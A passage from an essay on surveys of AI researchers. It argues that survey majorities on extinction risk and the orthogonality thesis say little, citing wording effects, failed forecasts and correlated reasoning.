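The survey is better known for its questions about extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises this framing. Those answers are less useful for assessing views on the orthogonality thesis than the ones about Russell's argument, because estimates of extinction risk also depend on how soon respondents expect powerful AI and whether they think people could stop it.

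The answers may be out of date too. Replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. Even that survey came before most of the reinforcement learning that now shapes the strongest models.

### Why a majority doesn't settle it

Expert opinion is most useful when experts have often made similar judgements and found out whether they were right. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, and AI researchers have had trouble with easier predictions. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI less than an even chance of being able to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous maths problems, within ten years. Three years later, djbinder reported that AI had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

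Wording also changed the answers a lot. The respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

A large number of respondents adds little evidence if they all rely on the same few arguments. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all take their answer from the same book, the majority will be right 60% of the time, as often as a single reader. Many people with views on the orthogonality thesis got them from Bostrom or from replies to him.

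Surveys are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Field's respondents tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can switch off and one that expects it to become an agent with drives of its own. Experiments on how trained systems behave could change minds in either camp. They would do much less to settle the dispute between internalists and externalists, who could watch the same machine break its stated principles and still disagree about whether it had made a moral judgement.
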